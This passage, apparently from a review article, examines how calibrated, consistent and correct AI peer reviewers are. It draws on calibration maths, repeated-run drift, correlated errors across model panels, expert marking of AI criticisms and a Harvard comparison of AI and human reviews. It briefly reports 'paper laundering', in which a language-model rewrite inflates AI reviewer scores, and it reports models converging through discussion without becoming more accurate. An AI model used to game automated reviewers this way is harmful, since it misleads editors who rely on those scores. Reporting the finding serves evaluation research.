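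After scaling, PaperScorer's expected calibration error was 0.02 to 0.03 on the test papers. After the same scaling, Jev's was 0.05 on ICLR papers and 0.02 on arXiv papers. The two differed far more in how often they were confident. PaperScorer had at least 70% confidence for about a third of ICLR papers and over half of arXiv papers, and it was right on nearly 80% and 85% of these. Jev reached 70% for only 6% and 12% of papers, so an editor could rely on far fewer of its decisions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini are missing from this comparison because they gave ratings from 1 to 10, which are not probabilities.

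### How predictable decisions can be

Even a perfect reader of papers could not predict every decision, because committees are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees decide independently on the same submissions. *The Review Lottery* (2026) reports that they disagreed on 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021. Konan and colleagues used the 2021 result to estimate the highest accuracy a predictor could reach.

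Suppose each paper has a probability $p$ that a randomly chosen committee would accept it. Committees accepted about 26% of papers, so the average of $p$ is 0.26. The two committees disagree when one accepts and the other rejects, which has probability $2p(1-p)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[2p(1-p)] = 0.23 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[p^2] = 0.26 - \frac{0.23}{2} = 0.145$$

The variance of $p$ is then $0.145 - 0.26^2 \approx 0.077$. If every paper were a clear accept or a clear reject, the variance would be $0.26 \times 0.74 \approx 0.192$. By this measure, differences between papers account for about 40% of the variation in decisions, and the rest depends on which committee reviews each paper.

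Turning this into a limit on accuracy also requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution of $p$. Konan and colleagues chose a beta distribution, and matching the two averages gives parameters of about 0.39 and 1.10. Under this distribution, many papers have a $p$ near zero, and the rest are spread widely. A predictor given each paper's $p$ would do best by always picking the more likely outcome. Its accuracy would be the average of $\max(p, 1-p)$, which is 83.3%.

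The test data contain equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, so acceptance is more likely than at the conference. In these data, a paper with $p = 0.26$ has even odds of acceptance, so the best rule is to predict "Accept" whenever $p$ is above 0.26. Under the fitted distribution, this rule is right for about 83% of accepted papers and 78% of rejected ones. The average is 80.2%, which is the accuracy ceiling that Konan and colleagues report.

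They describe this figure as a soft reference point, and it is rough. The fitted distribution implies that a second committee would reject 44% of the papers the first had accepted, somewhat less than the "roughly half" observed in the experiments. Using the 2014 disagreement rate in the same calculation, with the acceptance rate still at 26%, lowers the ceiling to about 77%. If ICLR committees are about as consistent as those of NeurIPS, PaperScorer's 68.3% on ICLR papers is therefore roughly 9 to 12 points below the ceiling. Its 77.5% on arXiv papers is not comparable with the ceiling, because the labels come from matching titles and the accepted papers are often versions uploaded after review, which the authors may have improved in response.

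### When the base rate changes

A calibrated probability holds for a particular mix of papers. PaperScorer's balanced probabilities assume that half of all papers get in, but at ICLR it is closer to three in ten. For a conference with acceptance rate $\pi$, Konan and colleagues adjust the log-odds:

$$p_{\text{cal}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell}{\tau} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. The adjustment lowers a paper's 70% chance of acceptance in a balanced pool to 50% at a conference that accepts 30% of submissions, and to 21% at one that accepts 10%. At real acceptance rates, the calibration error was 0.13 without the adjustment and between 0.02 and 0.03 with it.

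The base rate also changes how far an editor can trust each verdict. On balanced data, the image model correctly classified 69% of accepted ICLR papers and 67% of rejected ones. At those rates, if a conference accepted 300 of 1,000 submissions, the model would output "Accept" for 207 of the accepted papers and 231 of the rejected ones. Only 207 of its 438 "Accept" verdicts would be right, or 47%, the figure that Konan and colleagues report for ICLR. They report that 82% of its "Reject" verdicts are right. The model is no worse at telling papers apart than it was on balanced data, but there are more rejected papers for it to misclassify.

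The formula can correct only for a known change in the base rate. When Konan and colleagues tested the text model trained on ICLR papers on the balanced arXiv set, it ranked papers about as well as it had on ICLR papers, with an AUROC of 0.723. But its probabilities were far too low for accepted papers, and it recognised only 28% of them, compared with 91% of rejected papers. Newer papers cause a similar problem. Accuracy fell sharply between 2025 and 2026 papers for every system tested, and models trained only on papers up to 2025 did poorly on those from 2026. An editor would have to recalibrate such a system regularly on recent decisions from the same venue.

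Ordinary ratings can also yield probabilities of acceptance if past decisions are available. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had three models rate 504 ICLR 2026 papers and fitted a curve from rating to acceptance, a method called Platt scaling. For all three models, these probabilities had a better Brier score than a constant probability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71. Because the probabilities come from comparing many earlier ratings with outcomes, a rating can help to predict the decision even if the model's stated confidence in it is useless.

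### Why calibration to decisions is not calibration to quality

A calibrated 70% from PaperScorer means that conferences accept about 70% of papers with that score, not that the work has a 70% chance of being sound. If committees favour long papers, a predictor of their decisions has to score them higher, and removing the effect of length would make its calibration worse. If a paper contains a fatal error that most committees would overlook, the calibrated answer is a high probability of acceptance.

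Konan and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not measure novelty or long-term impact. On ICLR 2025 papers, its correlation with later citations was about 0.25, roughly the same as for human review scores. This suggests that the model predicts citations about as well as the reviewers do, though the sample is small.

The probability can still help a system that writes reviews. Konan and colleagues gave it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before the agent reviewed a paper. The accuracy of the agent's decisions rose from 63.0% to 70.6%, mainly because it wrongly accepted fewer papers. Its reviews also agreed more with human reviews. But the agent received only a number and had to find reasons that fit it. Konan and colleagues warn that explanations written after the fact can be hallucinated, and that a wrong starting probability can lead to very different comments. An editor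 might therefore get a more reliable verdict without more reliable criticisms.

### A simulated task with known probabilities

Each real paper gets only one decision, so nobody knows the true probability that a particular paper will be accepted. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation instead. Each simulated submission has a fixed set of properties, such as novelty and soundness, and a fixed rule turns these properties into a decision. A short memo describes only some of them. Because Dai and colleagues defined the whole process, they can sum over the possible values of the omitted properties and calculate the exact probability of acceptance given the memo.

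One memo describes a theoretical paper that makes modest changes to existing techniques and addresses a problem of narrow interest. The argument is sound, and the paper scores 3.8 out of 5 for evidence and 3.9 for clarity of writing. The memo also mentions details such as the number of figures and the month of submission. The true probability of acceptance is 86%. A model sees 25 other memos with their outcomes and has to work out from them how a paper's features affect its chance of acceptance in this world.

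Dai and colleagues score the model's probability $q$ against the true probability $p^*$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = p^* \log\frac{p^*}{q} + (1-p^*)\log\frac{1-p^*}{1-q}$$

The measure is zero when the two are equal and grows fastest when the model comes too close to certainty. For the memo above, an answer of 95% scores 0.059 and an answer of 77% scores 0.026, although both are nine points off. The measure also penalises a model that gives every memo the average acceptance rate, which is perfectly calibrated but ignores the memo's content.

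Dai and colleagues tested eight ordinary generative models and eight "decision models", such as Jev, which are built to return probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra, a generative model, had the lowest average divergence on the peer-review task. Decision models offered most of the best combinations of price and quality across the three simulated tasks of peer review, credit risk and detecting secret messages. Jev's peer-review estimates improved with more labelled examples.

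The known probabilities can also be used to check the calibration measures. Dai and colleagues found that a common test of calibration within subgroups shows some error even for the true probabilities, because each memo in the sample has only one outcome. Studies of real papers have the same problem, but researchers cannot measure how large it is. ProbabilityBench is limited because its memos already state how sound and how novel the work is. A reviewer has to establish this from the paper, and that is most of the difficulty. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can turn given judgements into a probability, but not whether it can make those judgements well.

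### Repeating the same review

Users cannot always see a model's token probabilities, but they can run it on the same paper several times. For a one-word answer, the share of runs that give an answer estimates that answer's probability. If a model gives a rating of 6 a probability of 60%, about 60% of its runs will produce a 6. A model that reasons before it answers may reason differently in each run. Repeated runs can reflect this variation, while the probability of the final token in one run depends only on the reasoning in that run.

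However, the amount of variation depends on the temperature setting. At temperature $T$, the system raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. At temperature 0.3, a 60–40 split between two ratings becomes 79–21, and at temperature 0 the model always gives the more likely rating. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the scores more stable without making the model more certain.

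In October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested how consistently language models score a paper when they review it repeatedly. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that they generated nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026, with ten runs per paper under identical conditions. GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent model and gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of papers. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the share was in the low thirties. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

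Voss's view that this fails the most basic requirement of a reviewer seems too harsh. Ten identical scores in a row is a strict test. A model that gives its usual score 94% of the time, independently on each run, will produce ten identical scores only about 54% of the time. A one-point difference is also small compared with the differences between human reviewers of the same paper. The stable scores may be wrong, which is a more serious problem for an editor.

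*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six automated reviewers rate 150 papers more than once. The most consistent were Jev and a Claude Sonnet model asked only for a rating. Their ratings changed between two reviews of the same paper in only 5% and 6% of cases. But Jev rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of valid submissions. Unless the 150 papers were exceptionally good, Jev was far too lenient, and running it again would almost always have given the same lenient rating.

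The reason is simple. Suppose a model's ratings have a constant bias $b$ and a random error with variance $\sigma^2$ that differs from run to run. The average of $K$ runs then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

Repeating the review reduces the second term but not the first. The *Comparative Evaluation* study found this when it had GPT-4o-mini rate papers at temperature 0.3. The reliability of a single rating was 0.417, meaning that about 42% of the variance in ratings came from real differences between papers as the model judged them. By the standard formula for averages, five runs should raise reliability to about 0.78. But when the researchers counted ratings of 6 or more as acceptances, Cohen's kappa for agreement with the actual decisions, where 0 is chance level, stayed between 0.046 and 0.052 however many runs they averaged. When they instead used the base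 rate to set the cutoff, so that the model rejected the right share of papers, kappa was 0.288 with just one run.

A verdict made up of many parts can be less stable when the review is repeated. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on open research problems, uses an automated grader that passes a submission only if every relevant item passes, so one changed item can reverse the result. If each of 20 items has a 2% chance of changing, at least one will change in about a third of the repeats. A reviewing system that reports each item separately would let an editor see which one changed.

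If a criticism appears in three of ten runs, that is a good reason to check it. If it appears in all ten, the model clearly tends to raise it about this paper, but it may be misreading the paper the same way each time.

### Asking several models

A second model might not share the first one's mistakes. How much it adds depends on how far their errors are correlated. Suppose $n$ reviewers have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $r$. The variance of their average error is

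$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

With independent reviewers, an average of $m$ of them would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Correlation between errors | 3 reviewers | 8 reviewers | 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
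| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Eight reviewers with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.6 independent ones. Adding more helps very little, since the equivalent number of independent reviewers can't exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation, or 3.3 here. Even these figures are optimistic if all the models are too generous by the same amount, because a constant bias doesn't show up in a correlation and averaging doesn't remove it.

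*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a panel of models adds. It used 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025 and eight models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families. Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans' scores did, but all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors.

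The formula's 2.6 and the study's range of 2.4 to 3.0 are different quantities, although the range includes 2.6. The 2.6 is a number of imaginary reviewers with independent errors, calculated from an example correlation of 0.3. The study compares the panel with real human reviewers, whose errors are also somewhat correlated. If human errors had a correlation of 0.1, for instance, three human reviewers would be equivalent to 2.5 independent ones.

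Even with all their reviews pooled, the eight models also did not mention between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. As Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) points out, this measure gives no credit for weaknesses that only the models raised, and not everything a human reviewer raises is a real fault. Still, if none of the eight models mentions a problem, that is weak evidence that the paper has none.

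### What discussion does to a panel

Conferences usually let reviewers read each other's reviews and the authors' reply before an area chair makes a recommendation. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, the models moved together through the rebuttal, the discussion and the area chair's decision, and their shared errors persisted. According to Newsroom America, reading each other's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but no closer to human ratings. An editor could easily mistake this convergence for growing certainty.

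The researchers also had nine AI systems make the final decision. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read reviews by other models, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. If nine independent deciders each had a 30% chance of contradicting the conference, all nine would do so on about 2 papers in 100,000.

The conference's decision is itself partly a matter of chance, so these percentages need to be interpreted with care. Under the distribution fitted to the NeurIPS experiment, a decider who knew every paper's true chance of acceptance would still contradict one committee's decision about 17% of the time, and nine such deciders would all do so on the same papers. The gap between 11.2% and 5.8% is better evidence than either number, but it isn't conclusive, because the conference based its decision on those same human reviews, which gives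 them an advantage over any new set of reviews, however good. Unanimity among nine models clearly should not be treated as nine separate confirmations.

The study tested six remedies, including choosing more diverse models, pointing out weaknesses the models had missed and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. A remedy needs to do both, because making some reviewers worse can easily increase disagreement. A reviewer that rated papers at random would make errors uncorrelated with the others' but would contribute nothing to the panel.

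### Where shared errors come from

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann et al., 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, compared human and AI-generated reviews of ICLR 2026 papers. The AI reviews agreed too much with each other, both on the same paper and across different papers, which Baumann and colleagues call a "hivemind effect". The study by Kim and colleagues also found that the criticisms of different AI reviewers overlapped much more than those of different human reviewers.

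Agreement between reviews of different papers is particularly relevant to uncertainty, because the reviews should differ as the papers do. If a model asks for more experiments in 60% of its reviews and a second model independently does the same, both will make this request for 36% of papers by chance. An editor then learns little about any one paper from their agreement, and would learn more if both models rarely raised the objection they share. To judge this, the editor needs to know how often each model makes each kind of criticism, which the editor cannot learn from a single set of reviews.

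Baumann and colleagues also found that having a language model rewrite a paper, which they call "paper laundering", could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. If several models respond to the same features of style, a polished paper can mislead all of them, and their agreement will make the inflated scores look reliable.

Models share errors in other tasks as well. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, random errors would coincide 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, so a panel of better models may have more accurate members that are less independent of each other.

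*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference, where a model judges how two sentences are logically related. Each item had judgements from 100 people. Together, the nine models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring. Pairs of models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.755 to 0.781, but agreed with the human consensus on the same 100 items at only 0.524 to 0.597. Without the human labels, the agreement between models would have looked like good evidence that the classifications were reliable.

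Models can also agree because they are all correct. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models a record of planted errors and used them to decide whether a review had caught each one. The correlation between their verdicts was 0.90 to 0.93 for machine learning papers, about as expected when the answer can be looked up. Agreement between models is therefore most reassuring when each has checked the same claim against evidence, such as a table or a calculation in the paper. Most criticisms in a review come with no such record, so someone has to establish separately whether they are correct.

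## How often individual criticisms are correct

An author must decide how to respond to each criticism in a review, and a score for the whole paper doesn't help with that. The most detailed evidence on individual criticisms comes from Kim and colleagues, who recruited 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals.

### How the scientists marked the criticisms

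Of the 82 papers, 73 came from *Nature Communications*. Each had a public manuscript from before peer review, so the models could read the same version as the journal's reviewers. Kim and colleagues kept up to three official reviews per paper and split them by hand into individual criticisms.

In December 2025 the researchers had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. The models ran as agents that could open files, run the paper's code and search the web, but the researchers blocked sites that might carry the published version. Each model could raise at most five criticisms, most important first, and had to support each one with quotations. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that experts would check their claims, and told them to avoid speculation when uncertain.

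Each scientist worked in the paper's subfield and spent about three hours on a paper. A criticism counted as correct only if its main point was right and clearly stated, and the scientists were told to reject it if they had even slight doubt. They scored significance as 2 for a point that would improve the paper, 1 for a marginal one such as a typo, and 0 for one that the review would be better without. They marked evidence only for criticisms that scored at least 1 for significance.

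The table gives averages over papers. A criticism passed all three tests if it was correct, had the highest level of significance and had sufficient evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
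| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models' criticisms were correct less often than the top-rated human's. They were correct slightly more often than the lowest-rated human's, but that difference could be due to chance for each model. The gap to the top-rated human is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the scientist who marked a paper's criticisms then chose its best and worst human reviewers, and was more likely to choose as best a reviewer whose criticisms they had just marked correct.

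At an error rate of 16% per criticism, about half of all reviews with four criticisms would contain at least one wrong one, if errors were independent.

### Why the models did better on significance

The order reverses on significance, where all three models score higher than even the top-rated human. This is a real strength, but the instructions explain part of it. The prompt told the models to raise only significant issues and limited them to five, while human reviewers listed whatever they noticed, including typos. The limit seems to give the models an advantage in average significance, because a reviewer who can keep only five criticisms will drop the weakest, though Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for the models.

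The composite result also doesn't account for the length of the reviews. GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests significantly more often than the top-rated human's, and the other two models' results did not differ significantly from the top-rated human's. But the top-rated humans wrote much longer reviews. The scientists gave full marks 544 times to their criticisms and 259 times to GPT-5.2's. An author would therefore have received about twice as many first-rate points from the top-rated human, along with many more minor ones.

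The scientists' overall opinions were less favourable to the models than the composite was. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human review in 48.6% of assessments, and the reviews by Claude and Gemini in fewer than a third. The annotation sheet showed which reviews were AI-written, so these opinions were not blind.

### Whether agreement with a human reviewer helps

Kim and colleagues compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms and used GPT-5.4 to check whether both were the same objection to the same part of the paper. The criticisms matched in 20.9% of pairs from two different models, but in only 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers. The gap is partly due to length, because the share of matching pairs falls as reviews get longer. If two models write four criticisms each, there are 16 pairs, of which three or four match, so the models mostly repeat each other's criticisms.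 If two humans write nine each, there are about 80 pairs, of which two or three match.

Together, the three models commented on 83.0% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers had criticised, but they made only 46.3% of the humans' criticisms because they often objected to something different in the same part. A single model made 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as the 25.8% that another human made.

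About a quarter of the models' criticisms had no match among the human ones. Of these, 81.8% were correct, compared with 84.4% of those that a human had also raised, a difference that could be due to chance. If an editor used human agreement as a confidence signal, its AUROC would be about 0.52, barely above chance. GPT-5.4 sometimes misjudged whether two criticisms matched, which would hide part of any real difference, but the signal is clearly weak.

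### What the wrong criticisms have in common

Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviews into 16 categories. They attribute most incorrect criticisms to ignorance of a subfield's conventions, losing track of a long paper's content, and overstating minor issues.

The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that a model objected to something normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing the fitted parameters and simulation details that an outsider would need to reproduce the result. The expert agreed that the paper left them out but called the criticism irrelevant, because the collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep this material internal. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

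In 37 comments, a scientist pointed out that the paper contained what the model had said was missing. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air quality in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. The bias is real, but the manuscript describes a correction for it, with an equation, in lines 489 to 496. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the way agents handle long material. When the papers, code and search results no longer fit into the model's working context, the system replaces earlier parts with a summary, which loses details.

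A model can catch a false claim that something is missing by searching the manuscript again before it submits the review. Rereading would not have helped with the particle physics paper, because the manuscript does not describe what physicists at CERN usually publish. To avoid that mistake, the model would need to detect a gap in its knowledge of the field, which is much harder.

### Why agreement is high and kappa is low

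All these percentages depend on the scientists' verdicts. Where two scientists marked the same criticism, they agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. Kappa depends on the observed agreement $p_o$ and the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is about 0.80. If both scientists called the same share $q$ of criticisms correct, then $p_e = q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which makes $q$ about 0.89. The table gives rough estimates of how the verdicts were divided for every 100 criticisms, based on these numbers and the separate agreement figures that Kim and colleagues give for human and AI reviews.

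| Criticisms | Kappa | Both say correct | They disagree | Both say incorrect | Chance that the second expert confirms an "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.28 | 82 | 14 | 4 | 36% |
| From AI reviews | 0.47 | 80 | 12 | 7 | 54% |
| From human reviews | 0.12 | 83 | 15 | 2 | 20% |

The high agreement comes almost entirely from criticisms that both scientists accepted. When one scientist rejected a criticism, the other rejected it only about a third of the time.

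Gwet's AC1, which Kim and colleagues prefer, is 0.82 because it sets the agreement expected by chance at $2q(1-q)$, about 0.20 here. It therefore treats much more of the scientists' agreement on the criticisms they both accepted as beyond chance than kappa does. AC1 is a reasonable guide to whether a second scientist would find a similar percentage of criticisms correct. The low kappa matters more for calibration, because a confidence rating is useful only if it identifies which criticisms are wrong.

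Models still make more errors than humans after allowing for this noise, and the difference may be even larger. Based on single verdicts, about 14% of AI criticisms and 10% of human ones in these data were wrong. Counting only the errors that both scientists confirmed, the rates are about 7% and 2%. The two scientists seem to have disagreed about many of the rejected human criticisms, but they more often agreed that the models' mistakes were wrong.

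Judgements of significance are less reliable than judgements of correctness. The scientists chose the same level of significance for only 59.9% of the criticisms that both had marked (kappa 0.31). GPT-5.2's lead on the composite depends heavily on these judgements, so it is also less reliable than the correctness figures.

The disagreement between experts also limits what a test of discrimination can show. When both experts reject equal shares, using one expert's verdicts to predict the other's gives an AUROC of $(1+\kappa)/2$, or about 0.74 for AI criticisms. A model whose confidence reached 0.70 against a single expert's verdicts would therefore be nearly as informative as a second specialist in the field, even though its score might look mediocre. Predictions on a finer scale than yes or no could score somewhat above 0.74.

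### PeerReview Bench

Repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model would be impractical, so Kim and colleagues built an automatic version called PeerReview Bench. An AI marker applies the three tests to a model's criticisms of 78 papers. Precision is the share of the model's criticisms that pass all three. Recall is the share of the best human criticisms that the model also raises. A human criticism counts as one of the best if it got full marks in both of two markings. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

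| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6% |

An F1 of 41% to 51% is mostly due to low recall and does not mean that half of a model's criticisms are wrong. A model that makes five criticisms cannot cover everything that several human reviewers noticed, and a valid point that none of them made does not raise its recall. Human reviewers might not score much higher, because they seldom repeat each other's criticisms. When Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 in their own reviewing service with a limit of 15 criticisms, recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3% and precision rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%.

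The benchmark's precision figures are probably too high. Scientists judged 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct and gave full marks to 60.0%. On the benchmark, 88.9% of the same model's criticisms pass all three tests, which is more than the scientists judged correct. Kim and colleagues used a later version of the agent software and slightly fewer papers for the benchmark, but a lenient grader is the more likely explanation for the difference. They list excessive leniency towards technically detailed criticisms among the grader's failings.

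The researchers chose AI markers because the models agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on correctness 87.9% of the time. But the scientists called about 89% of these criticisms correct, so a program that always answered "correct" would have agreed with them at that same rate. High raw agreement therefore cannot show that a model recognises wrong criticisms.

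### What this means for a model that doubts its own criticisms

The prompt for the agents in the study included a step, marked as very important, in which they had to confirm that each criticism on their list was factually correct and significant. The scientists still rejected 14% to 18% of the criticisms that remained after this step. Kim and colleagues ran no reviews without the instruction, so nobody knows how many errors it removed.

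The study also did not collect a confidence rating for each criticism. It therefore provides the base rates that a calibrated reviewer's confidence should match on average, but it cannot measure calibration or discrimination. Adding a probability to each criticism would have taken little extra work, because the study already had the expert verdicts, which took the most effort.

Such probabilities could usefully differ from paper to paper. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which differences between papers account for about a quarter of the variation in correctness, on the log-odds scale. For GPT-5.2, this means that about 90% of criticisms are correct on a typical paper, 76% on a paper one standard deviation harder, and 96% on one that much easier. A reviewer that could tell hard papers from easy ones could adjust its confidence accordingly. However, a single scientist marked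 most of the papers, so some may appear hard only because their markers were strict.

Even a specialist's doubts about AI criticisms would be wrong fairly often. If a second specialist read 100 of these criticisms and flagged the doubtful ones, the figures above suggest that they would flag about 13 or 14, and that the first expert would consider roughly six of those correct. A flag this reliable is a good reason for an editor to check a criticism, but a weaker reason to delete it unread, which is what a system does when it withholds its own doubtful points.

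### The Harvard comparison

A more recent study by King and Worthington (2026), *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, however, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better by every measure they could construct.

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who must read the whole paper and write at least one and a half pages of constructive comments. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. The study used all 124 eligible papers from 2019 to 2026, with 134 human reviews.

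Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. In the "matched" condition it had the manuscript, the instructions given to human reviewers and no tools. In the "tuned" condition it had a prompt written for it and could search the web. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then judged each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), which covers the 28 October version, reports that the tuned AI review won 132 pairs and the human review won none. In the other two pairs, the preference changed with the order of the reviews. One figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. GPT-5.5 also compared the reviews in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. A figure on King and Worthington's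 web page shows that the AI review ranked higher in at least 87% of pairs in every area.

A language model judge may prefer AI reviews simply because of their style. To test this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their advantage, and they also kept it among reviews of similar length (Turner 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). GPT-5.5 made its main ranking from the reviews alone. When it later received the full manuscripts, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs (Dolan 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

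Three former journal editors, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. This is the best evidence that the result does not just reflect one model's preferences. But all three judged the same ten pairs, and even ten wins out of ten would be compatible with a true win rate as low as about 74%. The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a criticism was clear and plausible, but they could hardly judge whether it was true.

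### Why the two studies disagree about errors

King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. According to EconoTimes, 57 of 1,039 assessments of claims in the matched AI reviews found an error (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for the human reviews (15.9%). Kim and colleagues, however, found that the top-rated human was wrong less often than any model.

Much of the conflict probably comes from the definition of an error. The Harvard check counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. It would catch Claude's mistake about the air quality paper but miss GPT-5.2's complaint about the particle physics paper, since that manuscript did leave out the details. The most common complaint in Kim and colleagues' study would therefore barely affect the Harvard figures.

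The tasks differed too. Opus 4.8 is newer than the models in the Nature-family study, and in the matched condition it read one manuscript instead of a folder of supplements and code, so it had less material to keep track of. The papers it reviewed came mainly from the social sciences. These differences could have reduced the AI's real error rate, and neither study can separate their effects from the effect of the definition.

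Two smaller comparisons that King and Worthington cite also conflict. For 119 manuscripts at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who or what had written them. Reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini scored above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results can be true, because a well-written review can still cover fewer issues. Neither result shows how often the criticisms were correct.

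### Replies to the Harvard study

Turner thinks the design favoured the human reviewers in some ways, because rapidPeer pays its reviewers and chooses them carefully. Turner accepts the result for reviewing that helps authors improve a paper, but argues that an accountable person should still decide what to publish. King and Worthington tested only the first task, and did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better revisions.

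*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) is more critical and reports several objections from other researchers. One is that almost all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington say some were purely qualitative. Another is that a language model generated the areas of comparison and nobody measured how far people would have chosen the same ones, although experts did check the areas. There were also signs that the editors were not specialists in the papers' subjects.

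The last objection is the most serious for correctness. The Nature-family study shows that many bad criticisms look reasonable to anyone outside the subfield, so editors without that background would be likely to accept them. Erz also finds a win rate near 100% suspicious because social scientists rarely see such strong effects. That argument is weaker, because a win rate measures how consistently a judge prefers one review, not by how much, and a modest advantage in every review could produce a rate that high. Despite these objections, Erz credits the study with many robustness checks and considers language models excellent at reviewing papers.

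### Whether any of the Harvard measures tests calibration

None of the rankings, ratings or checks of claims tests calibration. The rankings and ratings show which review a judge preferred, and a judge without the manuscript may prefer a review because it is worded confidently. King and Worthington's check of claims comes closest because it shows whether each claim is correct, but they had no stated probabilities to compare with those verdicts. They could test calibration by having a model rate its confidence in each of its claims and comparing these confidence ratings with the verdicts they already have.

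How well calibrated an automated reviewer appears depends heavily on the standard used to judge its errors. A reviewer that attached 95% confidence to everything it wrote would be almost perfectly calibrated under the Harvard check, which found no error in 94.5% of assessments, but overconfident by 9 to 13 percentage points under the scientists' verdicts in the Nature-family study.

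## Whether a reviewer stays silent when it has no grounds

Expert marking shows how often a model's criticisms are correct, but not whether the model would have objected just as readily to a paper without the fault. To find that out, a researcher has to ask the model about faults that a paper does not have and see whether it declines to answer.

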